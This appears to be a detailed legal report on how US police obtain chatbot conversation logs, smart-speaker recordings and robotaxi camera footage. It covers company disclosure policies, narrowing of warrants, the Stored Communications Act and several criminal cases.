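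| Process for non-content records | Subpoena, court order or warrant | Valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant | Subpoena, court order or warrant |
| Process for content | Warrant or equivalent | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| What the request must specify | Account, categories of records, period and due date | Nature of the inquiry | User, exact information and its relevance to the investigation |
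| Vague or overly broad requests | Do not meet the required form | May reject | Will not process |
| Data of business customers | No stated rule | Usually sends the officer to the customer first | No stated rule |

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies surveillance law at Stanford University, calls xAI's policy "more ambiguous" than OpenAI's. She does not make the same complaint about Anthropic's policy, although its wording is just as open. xAI and Anthropic may well insist on a warrant for content in practice, since a subpoena for someone's conversations is arguably invalid after *Warshak*, the 2010 email ruling. But if a company publishes a warrant requirement, its staff can cite it when a detective brings a subpoena and a deadline, and users can hold the company to it.

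*Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes how the FBI used a warrant to get a stalking suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. The stalker had sent harassing messages and made hoax emergency calls to bring armed police to people's homes. When agents searched the suspect's house, the suspect admitted to using AI, and the browser history on a seized Chromebook showed searches for Grok. The FBI used this evidence to get the warrant. The warrant is still sealed, so nobody outside the case knows how much data it covered.

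Anthropic's practice of sending police to its business customers makes sense when the suspect is one employee of a large firm, because the firm can find the right account and has its own lawyers. It works less well when the suspect owns the firm. Anthropic promises to do this only "generally", so it can still answer the officer directly.

### Finding the right account

OpenAI requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, and a person's name is rarely enough. In its guidance for civil lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, an internet address, a street address or a phone number alone. Many people share a name, and everyone in a student hall may share an internet address. If staff guess wrong, police can read a stranger's conversations.

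A suspect may also have more than one account. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. A warrant that names only one account doesn't authorise the company to hand over the other, even if the two are clearly linked. Telling the officer that the second account exists would also disclose customer information. Staff can safely preserve the second account's records and wait for the officer to ask for them, perhaps after noticing a second email address in the first account's records.

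### Narrowing a warrant for "all records"

Suppose a warehouse burns down on the night of March 14, 2026. Police suspect one of its owners, who raised the insurance cover on February 10 and gave them a false alibi when interviewed on March 20. They know the email address on his ChatGPT account, and a judge signs a warrant for "all records associated with the account". The owner opened the account 800 days ago and starts about five conversations a day, so the warrant covers about 4,000 conversations. It also covers his uploads, voice recordings, generated images, saved memories, payments and logins.

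This warrant does not meet OpenAI's requirements because it specifies no time period or categories of records. A staff member calls the detective, and they go over what the evidence supports.

| Limit | What the company hands over | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything in the account | 4,000 |
| Date: February 10 to March 20 | Everything from those 39 days | 195 |
| Data type | Text and uploaded files from those days; logins for March 13 to 15; name and payment details | 195 |
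| Topic: the fire, the warehouse, the insurance, his movements that night | The same, but police may keep only what relates to these subjects | 12 |

The date limit does the most to narrow the warrant. The period covered runs from the insurance change to the interview because police can give a judge a reason for both dates. They could ask for an earlier start if they had, say, a January email in which the man complained about his debts.

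The limit on data types excludes the generated images and the audio of conversations that police will already have as text. It also treats logins separately, since police want those to find out whether his phone was on his home network during the fire, and three days of records are enough to establish this.

Limiting a warrant by topic is harder, because someone has to read the conversations to apply the limit. The company could search for "fire" and "insurance", but it would miss a conversation about how long a cigarette keeps smouldering on cardboard. Its staff would also be deciding what counts as evidence in a case they know little about. Federal warrants for email accounts usually avoid this by listing what the company must disclose and, separately, what investigators may then keep. In this example the company sends 195 conversations and police keep 12, so an officer still sees 183 others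 about the man's health, children or work. The only way to reduce that number is to narrow the date range.

Narrowing the warrant can also exclude evidence that helps the suspect. For example, he may have asked ChatGPT several questions about flammable materials in January, after an inspector told him to improve the building's fire safety. But he can export his own history, and his lawyer can submit the January conversations to the court.

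The company's staff can't rewrite a warrant on their own authority. The detective can agree in writing to accept less, or go back to the judge for an amended warrant. If the detective refuses, the company can ask a court to step in, but its position is weak. The Stored Communications Act's procedure for contesting a burdensome 2703(d) order does not cover warrants. In 2017 New York's highest court held that Facebook could not appeal a judge's refusal to cancel 381 warrants for its users' accounts. Stephanie Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado, who directed Google's work with law enforcement for 13 years, want Congress to rewrite the Act to give companies a clearer role in raising objections (*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, 2026).

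Courts can review a broad warrant at the suspect's trial, but they may still allow the evidence. In *United States v. Blake* (2017), a federal appeals court criticised warrants that had demanded almost everything in a Facebook account, but allowed the evidence because the agents had relied on the warrants in good faith. A call from the company's staff may therefore be the last real check before police read the conversations.

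A warrant for chatbot records can be narrow. One federal warrant to OpenAI, part of an effort to identify an unknown user, covered two specific prompts and the replies to them, on stated dates. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a 2026 conference panel at which lawyers expected courts to favour demands like that over broad ones.

### Preserving, notifying and producing

The company should copy the data the warrant covers before it notifies the user or does anything else that might alert them, because the user could delete the conversations first. OpenAI tells the user about the demand before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or an exception such as an emergency applies.

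Then the company extracts the data. OpenAI promises to provide "only the data specified in the legal process" and reserves the right to ask to be reimbursed for its costs. xAI limits its duty to data it is "reasonably able to retrieve".

Time zones and multiple versions of an exchange can cause a search of chat logs to miss evidence. Companies commonly record times in UTC, the international standard, which is seven hours ahead of California in mid-March. A message that the warehouse owner typed at 8 p.m. on March 14 would appear in the log at 3 a.m. on March 15, and a search with the wrong cut-off could miss it. ChatGPT users can also edit a prompt or ask for a new answer, which creates several versions of the same exchange. If the export contains only the last version, police won't see that the chatbot refused twice before it answered.

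### Certifying the records

None of the three companies' policies covers the last step, making the records usable in court. Someone has to show that a document is what the prosecution claims it is. Under Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a company can do this with a signed certificate, which saves an employee from testifying. The signer certifies that the company made and kept the records in its regular business, or that they came from a computer process that produces accurate results. The other side must get a copy in time to challenge it.

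A certificate can't establish who was typing. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a case about Facebook messages between a man and several teenage girls, the appeals court held that Facebook could certify which accounts were involved and when the messages were sent, but that prosecutors had to prove by other means that the man had written them. They did so partly through the girls' testimony. A chatbot log has no human recipient who could testify, so prosecutors must rely on logins, the device, or details that only the suspect knew. Police could easily tie Ryan Schaefer to the conversation about the wrecked cars because they found it on the phone he had handed them.

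A user's prompts and the chatbot's replies are also treated differently as evidence. Prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own words against him, so his prompts are usually admissible. The chatbot's replies mostly serve as context. If ChatGPT told the warehouse owner that a cigarette burns for 15 minutes, its answer can help show what he believed, but a prosecutor who wants to prove the burning time needs an expert. A careful company would record which version of the model wrote the replies, since it will probably have replaced that version by the trial.

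### What goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to send more data than the warrant covers. If the company's export tool downloads a whole account, staff have to remove the excess by hand, and an employee may skip that step. Users can sue a company that breaks the Act's disclosure rules, according to Pfefferkorn's slides. Good-faith reliance on a warrant or court order is a defence, but it is hard to claim for data the warrant never mentioned. A second employee who compares the files with the warrant before they go out would catch most of these errors.

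Missing the deadline can be expensive. In January 2023, federal prosecutors served Twitter with a warrant for data from Donald Trump's account and an order not to tell him. Twitter withheld the data while it challenged the secrecy order. A judge set a new deadline in February, with a fine of $50,000 for the first day of delay that would double daily. Twitter finished three days late and had to pay $350,000. A company that wants to challenge a secrecy order should therefore file its objection early and prepare the data in the meantime.

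One person's chatbot records also contain information about other people. Users paste in emails from colleagues, photograph their children's homework and describe their friends' illnesses. In a ChatGPT group chat, several account holders write in the same conversation, so a warrant for one of them brings in the words of the others. Some couples share a login. The company can't remove all of this, because a friend's message may be the evidence police need. But it can point out the problem to the officer, who can ask the judge to add rules about who may read unrelated material and when police must delete or seal it.

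Chats may also contain legally protected material. In June 2026 a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, quashed a civil subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and preparation for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Judge Rakoff had ruled the opposite way in the Heppner case. OpenAI's staff have no practical way to tell which conversations a court would protect. A user who learns of the demand can argue that the chats are protected, and prosecutors can have lawyers from outside the case review them first.

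### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

OpenAI's policy follows the categories of the Stored Communications Act, but it is unsettled whether the Act applies to chatbots at all.

The Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets its users send or receive messages. A remote computing service provides the public with storage or processing on someone else's computer. A chatbot looks like a remote computing service, because a user sends it text to process, and perhaps also like an electronic communication service.

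A conversation with a machine is less obviously a communication, but Pell and Salgado argue that it counts as one. They write that Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly and didn't require a second person. It knew that people would send data to a computer service just to have it stored or processed, which is what happens to a prompt. Pfefferkorn adds that visiting a website also involves exchanging data with a machine, and that courts have readily treated those exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Courts have disagreed more about which parts are content, but they have included search queries and the text people type into web forms. She counts the chatbot's replies as content because they too carry the "substance, purport, or meaning" of the exchange. Section 2702 supports her, since it expressly protects material "created by means of computer processing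 of communications received" from a customer.

The federal government seems to agree. The affidavit for the narrow OpenAI warrant cited the Act as the court's authority to issue the warrant. Pfefferkorn treats this as close to a concession, but she allows that the agent, from Homeland Security Investigations in Portland, Maine, may have copied his usual paragraph about email. He also had a practical reason to cite the Act, because a federal judge can normally issue search warrants only for property in the judge's own district, and OpenAI is in California. The Act lets a court with jurisdiction over the crime issue a warrant to a provider anywhere in the country.

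The opposing argument comes from another part of section 2702. The Act protects data on a remote computing service only if the company holds it "solely" to provide storage or processing to the customer, and isn't authorised to read it for other purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic train models on consumer chats when the user's settings allow it, which is another purpose. The rules for electronic communication services may not cover chat histories either, because they protect only messages in transit or in backup storage, and a history that the user scrolls through every day doesn't clearly fit either description.

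A California appeals court accepted an argument like this in July 2024. A man accused of murdering his brother wanted the brother's social media messages from Snap and Meta. The court held that the Act did not stop the companies from disclosing them, because both could use their customers' messages for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, called the ruling a "whopper" that would upset decades of settled understanding. The California Supreme Court took up the case, and a brief recorded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) urges it to restore the protection. The Chamber still listed the case as pending in July 2026.

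If the appeals court is right, whether the Act applies could depend on a company's privacy settings. A business account that the developer promises never to use for training would have a good claim to protection, unlike a free account with training switched on. Most users would not know that the setting affected their legal position. The lawyers on the conference panel thought that many chatbots probably do fall under the Act, but conceded that a court could decide otherwise because of the Act's outdated definitions. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the same definitions also affect foreign-intelligence surveillance and international agreements on police access to data.

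Even if a court clearly ruled that the Act covers chatbots, the Act would not always require a warrant. The 180-day exception would remain, and Pell and Salgado (2026) note that on some readings the warrant requirement also lapses once the user has opened a message. Chatbot users have normally read every reply on the screen, so on that reading the Act would require a warrant for hardly any of the history. Pfefferkorn's conclusion that the Act means "get a warrant" therefore depends heavily on *Warshak* and on the practices that companies adopted after it. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace these rules with a single warrant requirement for content.

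### What Judge Corley decided

On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, considered whether the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was handling lawsuits in which victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, families and the government of British Columbia accuse OpenAI of negligence. OpenAI wanted the shooter's chat logs in the court file kept secret, citing the Act, the continuing police investigation and the province's privacy law.

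Corley refused to seal the logs as a whole, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). American courts presume that the public may see court records, so OpenAI had to give compelling reasons for secrecy, and Corley ruled that it had not. The police had not asked her to seal anything, the province opposed sealing, and the press had already published many of the conversations. She also ruled that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had asked for, mainly of advice about making weapons and explosives, and ordered the release of the rest on December 8. The two sides have 14 days to propose a way of filing the weapons material under seal.

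Corley did not rule that the Act excludes chatbots, only that OpenAI had not met its burden of proof on its own motion. Another company with a fuller argument could persuade another judge, or even Corley. The case involved no warrant or police demand, so she had no reason to decide what legal process police need. Her order doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers who want chat logs from OpenAI now have a federal ruling to quote, and few other judges have considered the question.

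OpenAI's arguments in different lawsuits are also in tension. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that users had consented to its terms, which tell them that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. The Act permits disclosure with a user's consent, so a court that accepted this argument in full could conclude that many ChatGPT conversations have little protection even if the Act covers them.

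### If the Act does not apply

Without the Act, the warrant requirement for chats would rest on the Fourth Amendment and on company policy. The lawyers on the conference panel argued that the Fourth Amendment is enough. They stressed that chatbots are becoming indispensable and that police can look back through years of chats with very little effort. The Supreme Court's later *Chatrie* decision strengthened their case.

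The third-party doctrine is still the main obstacle, and the panel warned that a product's design could make it harder to overcome. If a chatbot passes a user's request to outside plug-ins or other AI agents, more companies see it, and a judge might find it harder to call the conversation private.

Losing the Act's ban on voluntary disclosure would be a bigger change. The Fourth Amendment has no such rule for companies, because it restricts the government. Suppose a detective asks a small chatbot developer for a user's conversations without any paperwork, and the developer wants to help. Under the Act, handing them over would normally be illegal. Without the ban, the user might argue that the company acted for the police because the detective asked first, but that argument would fail if the company had offered the chats unprompted. Pell and Salgado (2024) warned that the California ruling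 would free companies to sell message content and, in some circumstances, to give it to the government without a warrant.

Other laws would still provide some protection. A company that breaks its own privacy promises risks a lawsuit or action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. California requires its own state and local police to get a warrant for electronic communications, but that law doesn't bind the FBI or police in other states. OpenAI's policy would still require a warrant or an emergency, but OpenAI could change it at any time.

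Private parties would also benefit if the Act did not cover chatbots. For years technology companies have relied on the Act to refuse criminal defendants' subpoenas for users' messages. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, has argued that courts misread the Act here, and that defendants must be able to get evidence that could clear them. Didwania (2023), in *A Response to Professor Wexler*, replies that the Act's ban on disclosure to "any person or entity" does not allow this. That dispute would not arise for chatbots outside the Act, so a man accused of assault could subpoena OpenAI for his accuser's conversations with ChatGPT. They might show that she had invented the story, or they might contain only what she had confided about that night. OpenAI could still object that the subpoena was too broad, and its civil guidance says it may narrow or decline such requests.

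Investigators would also lose some powers if the Act did not cover chatbots. The Act requires a provider to preserve data when an officer asks, and it allows a federal judge in Maine to issue a warrant for records in California. It also lets the government ask a court to forbid a provider from revealing a subpoena, the power at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *In re Sealed Case* (2025). Prosecutors would have to find other authority for each of these steps, so they too have reasons to want chatbots covered.

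## Requests for voice assistant recordings

Police serve warrants for smart-speaker recordings in the same way as for chatbot logs, but the recordings usually contain much less information. A chatbot log holds whole conversations, while a speaker normally saves only the few seconds after someone activates it. The three best-known American cases all involved killings in which police or prosecutors hoped that a speaker running Amazon's Alexa assistant had recorded the violence, but no public account shows that one had.

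### What a smart speaker keeps

The microphone in an Amazon Echo is on all the time. A small program on the device checks the last few seconds of sound for the wake word, usually "Alexa", and continually overwrites that audio. After a match, a light comes on and the device sends audio to Amazon's servers until the person seems to have finished speaking. The servers turn the speech into text, work out what the person wants and send back a reply. Amazon saves the recording and creates a written transcript, according to the Justice Department.

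Each request to the assistant also leaves a record of the time, the device and the reply. If the household has connected its lights, locks or thermostat, there may be a log of their use too. A command to turn off the bedroom lamp at 2:40 a.m. shows that somebody was awake, even if the audio contains nothing else useful.

The device can also wake by mistake. Scientific American's *Your Echo Is Listening* concluded that police might have got a few seconds of audio if this had happened on the night of the death in the Arkansas case described below.

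Suppose a household makes 20 requests a day and each recording lasts five seconds. A warrant covering 48 hours would produce 40 recordings, or three minutes and 20 seconds of sound, about 0.1 percent of the period. Most of it would be requests for songs, timers and the weather. A quarrel would be recorded only if someone said the wake word during it, or said something the device mistook for the wake word.

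Police expect more audio partly because people describe these speakers as "always listening", which is true of the microphone but easily mistaken for constant recording. A detective can also draft a warrant for two days of audio in about an hour, and even a remote chance of finding a recording of the killing may seem worth that effort because it could decide the case. But a judge is supposed to require probable cause, and a speaker's presence near a crime is weak evidence that it recorded anything.

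### The Arkansas hot tub case

In November 2015 Victor Collins died in a hot tub at James Bates's house in Bentonville, Arkansas, after an evening of football and drinking with friends. Bates told police that he went to bed at 1 a.m. and found the body in the morning. Prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder and evidence tampering, alleging that he had hosed away blood.

Police searching the house noticed an Echo in the kitchen. Prosecutors said it had been streaming music that night, including to the back patio, according to Courthouse News. Police seized the device and served Amazon with a warrant for audio recordings, transcripts and other text records from a 48-hour period, along with account information. Amazon handed over Bates's subscriber details and purchase history but withheld the recordings and transcripts, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights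 group.

The police then tried to get the data without Amazon. A second warrant let them search the Echo and Bates's two phones, since the Alexa app on a phone can contain recordings or transcripts. They extracted data from the speaker and one phone, but the other phone was encrypted. In December 2016 the state told Amazon that it would enforce the original warrant, and on February 17, 2017, Amazon asked the court to quash it.

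Amazon argued that the First Amendment protected both users' requests to Alexa and Alexa's replies. It said requests were protected because people have a right to seek out books, music and information without the government watching. *Alexa*, an article on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, traces this argument to earlier cases about browsing. Amazon said replies were protected because they might contain expressive material the user had asked for, such as a podcast, and because they were also Amazon's own speech, in the way that some courts have treated search results as a search engine's speech. Some early reports wrongly said that Amazon had claimed constitutional rights for the device itself.

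Amazon wanted the state to meet a higher standard than the probable cause a warrant normally requires before police could get the recordings. The state would have to show a compelling need for the information and a sufficient connection between it and the investigation.

No judge ruled on this, because Bates agreed to release the recordings and the court cancelled the hearing it had scheduled for March 8. Amazon then gave the recordings to the police. The prosecutor, Nathan Smith, said investigators had found no evidence from the Echo, according to Neal in *Arkansas judge drops murder charge in Amazon Echo case*. Smith concluded that the evidence could support more than one reasonable explanation, and in November 2017 a judge dismissed the charges at his request. The Bentonville police disagreed and wanted a jury to hear the case.

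The investigators got more from records of water use at the house than from the voice assistant. According to Roberts (2016), the records showed unusually heavy use in the early hours, which prosecutors attributed to Bates hosing down the patio. The records could establish how much water had flowed and when, but not that Bates had used a hose.

### The New Hampshire murders

Christine Sullivan and Jenna Pellegrini died in January 2017 at Sullivan's home in Farmington, New Hampshire. Police found their bodies under the porch and seized an Echo from the kitchen, where prosecutors believed the killer had attacked Sullivan. Prosecutors charged Timothy Verrill, who worked in a drug operation run by Sullivan and her boyfriend.

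In November 2018 Judge Steven Houran ordered Amazon to produce the Echo's recordings from January 27 to 29, 2017, and identifying information, ABC13 reported. Prosecutors had told him that someone could have activated the device during the killing, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge orders Amazon to provide Echo recordings in double homicide case*. Houran found probable cause to believe that Amazon's records contained evidence of crimes against Sullivan, "including the attack and possible removal of the body from the kitchen", according to Fox News.

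That finding is hard to reconcile with how the device works. The police had good reason to think that a crime had taken place within range of the microphone, but the device would normally record an attack only if somebody said the wake word. Investigators did not know exactly when the women had died, so a better argument would have been that ordinary requests to Alexa could help show who was in the house, and alive, at a given time.

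The recordings described at Verrill's trial in March 2024 were of this ordinary kind. Court TV reported that Sullivan and Verrill had asked Alexa various questions on the morning of January 27. That was evidence that both were in the house that morning, though the jury also had footage from the home's security cameras showing who had come and gone. According to Court TV's summary of the closing argument, the prosecutor relied on a white cap with DNA consistent with Verrill's and Sullivan's, camera footage of a man in a similar cap, and Verrill's behaviour after the murders. Court TV did not mention any recording of the attack in its daily reports.

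The jury acquitted Verrill of first-degree murder but convicted him of two counts of reckless second-degree murder, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Statement on Guilty Verdicts in Verrill Double-Murder Trial* (2024). He received a sentence of 90 years to life. The Alexa recordings seem to have shown the jury a small part of the timeline, which other evidence also covered.

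### The Florida spear case

Silvia Galva died in July 2019 in the Hallandale Beach apartment she shared with her boyfriend, Adam Crespo, from a chest wound caused by a spear that was part of their bed. Crespo told police that he had been pulling her off the bed during an argument, then turned away and heard a snap. Nobody else saw what happened, so a recording of the argument could have helped either side.

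Florida police got a warrant for recordings from two Echo Dot speakers. Olmeda reported in the Sun Sentinel that investigators believed the devices might have picked up a fatal struggle. Engadget's *Florida police obtain Alexa recordings in murder case* (2019) noted that the warrant referred to recordings made with an Alexa voice command, which suggests that the police were hoping for an accidental activation and knew there would be no continuous recording. They obtained audio from both devices, according to the BBC's *Florida cops hope Alexa can solve bizarre spear murder case*.

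The Sun Sentinel later reported that none of it was useful, according to The Nightly's *Adam Crespo*. At the trial in August 2025, the prosecution relied on physical evidence instead. The blade had gone through Galva's body and pierced the sheets, and a medical examiner testified that the angle and force of the wound proved homicide, according to Law&Crime's *Man who drove 12-inch spear blade completely through girlfriend's chest*. Jurors convicted Crespo of second-degree murder in less than two hours, and he is serving a life sentence.

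Wide publicity about the warrant in 2019 may have encouraged other detectives to request speaker audio. The press did not report that the warrant had been no help until six years later, in a few lines of trial coverage.

### The children's recordings that Amazon kept

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which limits what online services may collect from children under 13 and how long they may keep it. The Justice Department's complaint alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default since at least May 2018. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon kept data even from profiles no longer in use, according to EPIC's *FTC announces $25 million fine against Amazon for kids privacy violations* (2023).

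The Commission also alleged that Amazon had disregarded parents' deletion requests. After a parent deleted a recording, the written transcript could remain elsewhere in Amazon's systems, even if the family believed the conversation had been erased. The transcript is often as useful to police as the audio and is far easier to search.

Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, overhaul its deletion practices and delete certain data, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*. By then, Amazon had sold well over 100 million Echo devices, according to the government's complaint, reproduced in Clym's *The FTC Settles Charges For COPPA Violation*. The children's privacy law applies to a small share of users, and no comparable federal law sets a limit for adults' recordings.

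### Alexa+, Siri and Gemini

Voice assistants now run on the same kind of model as chatbots, which changes what police can find. Users of Amazon's Alexa+, introduced in 2025, can type to it or ask follow-up questions aloud without repeating the wake word. A record of a long conversation about a marriage or a debt is much more like a ChatGPT log than a list of timer requests. At the start of 2026, the three companies' published rules differed mainly in how easily each company could connect a stored request to a person.

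| | Alexa and Alexa+ | Siri | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where processing happens | Amazon's servers | On the device for many requests, otherwise on Apple's servers | Mostly Google's servers |
| What the company stores by default | Recordings and transcripts, until the user deletes them | Transcripts under a random identifier for up to six months, then without it for up to two years | Conversations, for 18 months |
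| What the user can change | Delete recordings, set automatic deletion, or choose not to save them | Delete the history; audio is stored only if the user agrees | Delete conversations, shorten or extend the period, or turn saving off, which leaves a copy for up to 72 hours |
| What police need for content | A warrant | A warrant | A warrant |

Amazon used to let owners of a few Echo models have their speech converted to text on the device, so the audio never left the house. It withdrew that option in March 2025, shortly before the first customers received Alexa+. Users can still tell Amazon not to save recordings, but the audio now goes to its servers.

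Apple does not link Siri requests to the user's Apple account, so it has no simple way to find one person's requests among everyone else's. An officer with a valid warrant and a suspect's email address may get nothing from Apple, and the suspect's phone may be a better source.

Google makes an exception for Gemini conversations that a human reviewer has looked at. It can keep a copy for up to three years, separated from the account, even if the user deletes the original. Anthropic treats flagged chats similarly.

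### Could a chatbot company use Amazon's argument?

No court has ruled on the argument Amazon made in the Bates case, but judges have accepted similar ones about books. In 2002 the Colorado Supreme Court, in *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton*, stopped police from getting a bookshop's record of what it had mailed to a suspected drug maker. Officers had found drug-making manuals in his home and wanted proof that he had bought them. The court held that Colorado's constitution required police to show a compelling need for the record, and that they had not done so. Asking a chatbot how to make methamphetamine reveals at least as much about a person's curiosity as buying a manual does, so the part of Amazon's argument about users applies well to chatbots.

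The argument for requiring more than probable cause faces a serious obstacle in federal law. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a newspaper's office, but told judges to apply the warrant rules with particular care where free expression was at stake. In *New York v. P.J. Video* (1986), it held that a warrant to seize films needs only the usual probable cause. A chatbot company could reply that *P.J. Video* concerned the films a shop rented out, not a record of what one customer had watched, but a federal judge might well find that distinction too fine.

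The other half of the argument, that the replies are the company's own speech, is weaker. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. The argument also carries a commercial risk. If a developer tells one court that ChatGPT's answers are its own protected expression, a victim's family could use that claim against it when suing over those answers.

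Even a judge who accepted the heightened test would often find that police had met it. In the warehouse example, the state has a strong interest in solving an arson and good reason to search the 39 days between the insurance change and the interview. It would struggle to justify searching the other two years of conversations, but an ordinary objection that the warrant is too broad already covers those. For a warrant aimed at one suspect, the First Amendment would mostly strengthen a request for narrower dates and subjects.

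The First Amendment argument could be more useful against a subpoena, because it doesn't depend on whether users have a Fourth Amendment right in their chats or whether the Stored Communications Act covers them, and both questions are unsettled. Amazon has used the argument this way before. In 2007 a federal judge in Wisconsin refused to let a grand jury take the names of people who had bought used books through the site from a seller under investigation for tax fraud. Instead, he had Amazon write to the buyers and ask for volunteers. A chatbot company that received a subpoena for a witness's conversations could cite that decision and propose the same solution.

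## Requests for robotaxi camera footage

A robotaxi films the street the whole time it is driving, so a detective who learns that one passed a crime has good reason to ask for the video. Smart speakers usually miss crimes because nobody nearby says the wake word. Most of the American cases concern Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week in over 15 US cities, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026).

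### What the cars record

Waymo runs two models. The Jaguar I-PACE has 29 cameras and the newer Ojai has 13, according to eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US*. The Ojai's cameras capture 17 megapixels each, and Waymo (2026) says they outperform the I-PACE's larger set. The Ojai also has six radars and four lidar units, which measure distance with lasers (Waymo, 2024). Police mostly want the camera images, because those can show a face or a number plate, but radar tracks the speed of nearby objects and could help show how fast a fleeing car was going.

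Waymo (2026) describes what it collects in a privacy policy that it last updated on August 25.

| Record | When Waymo collects it | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior video | While the car is operating | Pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and their number plates |
| Cabin video | During trips | Riders |
| Cabin audio | During calls with support staff, or when a rider turns the microphones on | Riders |
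| Exterior sound | While the car listens for sirens, with safeguards meant to limit any capture of voices | Possibly anyone nearby |
| Trip and account data | On every trip | The account holder's name, payment details, route, pick-up and drop-off |

Waymo's staff use the cabin cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost property, help in emergencies and enforce the rules, according to Waymo's *Cameras inside the car*. InsideEVs reported that one Halloween, a car pulled over because five friends had squeezed into it, and a support worker told them over the speaker that the cameras had shown there were too many of them. Waymo also says it did not design its systems to identify individuals from the exterior video, but a police officer can read a number plate or recognise a face in the footage without Waymo's software.

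Waymo does not state in its privacy policy how long it stores video or how much of it leaves the car. It keeps account details and trip history while an account is active, and may keep other data for purposes such as investigations, disputes and product improvement. In 2019, when a detective in Chandler, Arizona, drafted a warrant for video from a Waymo that had driven past a suspect, the company still had the footage 25 days after filming it. Waymo's fleet is much larger now, and storing all its video presumably costs more, so police today can't count on the company keeping footage that long.

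Remote staff, who may be far away, can watch a car's cameras live. After a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an employee in Novi, Michigan, called 911, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

### The people outside the car

Street footage lacks most of the legal protection that chat logs have. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a Waymo is not its customer and is not communicating through it, so the Stored Communications Act's ban on voluntary disclosure almost certainly does not protect her. The Act's duty to preserve data on request covers communication and cloud providers, and may not bind a taxi company. An officer who phones Waymo and asks it to save a clip therefore depends partly on its voluntary cooperation, although a company that knowingly deletes evidence of a crime risks an obstruction charge.

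The Fourth Amendment adds little protection for street footage, so the main limit on police access is the operator's own policy. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements on public roads. When the Court protected phone location records in *Carpenter*, it said it was not calling into question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". If Waymo voluntarily gave a detective a clip of a street corner, it would probably break no federal law. If it refused and a grand jury subpoenaed the clip, a judge would be unlikely to require a warrant.

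The best argument for constitutional protection is that a robotaxi fleet films much of a city, rather than one doorway as a shop's camera does. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme that photographed the city from aircraft, because the images let officers trace people's movements over weeks. Someone whom police tracked across a city by combining video from hundreds of robotaxis could cite that ruling as well as *Carpenter*. A two-minute clip of one collision would not allow that kind of tracking.

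Riders have a stronger claim. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the source of the modern test for a search, the Court named a taxi among the places where a person may rely on the Fourth Amendment. The government would answer that riders accept terms that disclose the cameras. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* predicts that police will get route and payment data without a warrant under the third-party doctrine, and will also invoke the automobile exception, which lets officers with probable cause search a car without a warrant. The second worry seems overstated, because the exception covers a search of the car, not a demand that a company fetch video from its servers. After the *Riley* decision on phones, a court might well also require a warrant to search the car's computers.

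In Britain, where Waymo has been testing its cars, a passer-by can ask the company to provide a copy of the footage or erase it. The request form requires a precise place, date and time, and the person gets about 30 seconds of blurred video. Waymo also offers a form to people without accounts in the rest of Europe and in Canada. Only some US states give residents comparable rights. The British right is limited because Waymo relies on a provision of UK law that lets it process personal data to detect or investigate crime without weighing the individual's interests against its own.

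### Police requests from 2019 to 2025

In the 2019 case, a driver in a black Jeep Patriot hit a 32-year-old cyclist in Chandler and fled, leaving him in critical condition. A neighbour's camera had recorded the Jeep but not its number plate, and tips from the public did not help. A judge then signed a warrant for video from every Waymo in a square mile over half an hour. Two weeks later, Waymo sent footage of the Jeep passing one of its cars. According to Phoenix New Times' *Chandler Hit-and-Run Highlights Tech Companies’ Cozy Relationship With Police* (2020), the plate was not visible there either, and police suspended the investigation in November 2019.

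By 2022, a San Francisco police training document described self-driving cars as a possible source of video for investigations, according to IAPP's *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage*. Vice obtained the document through a records request. Waymo and its rival Cruise, then part of General Motors, said they gave police video only in response to a warrant.

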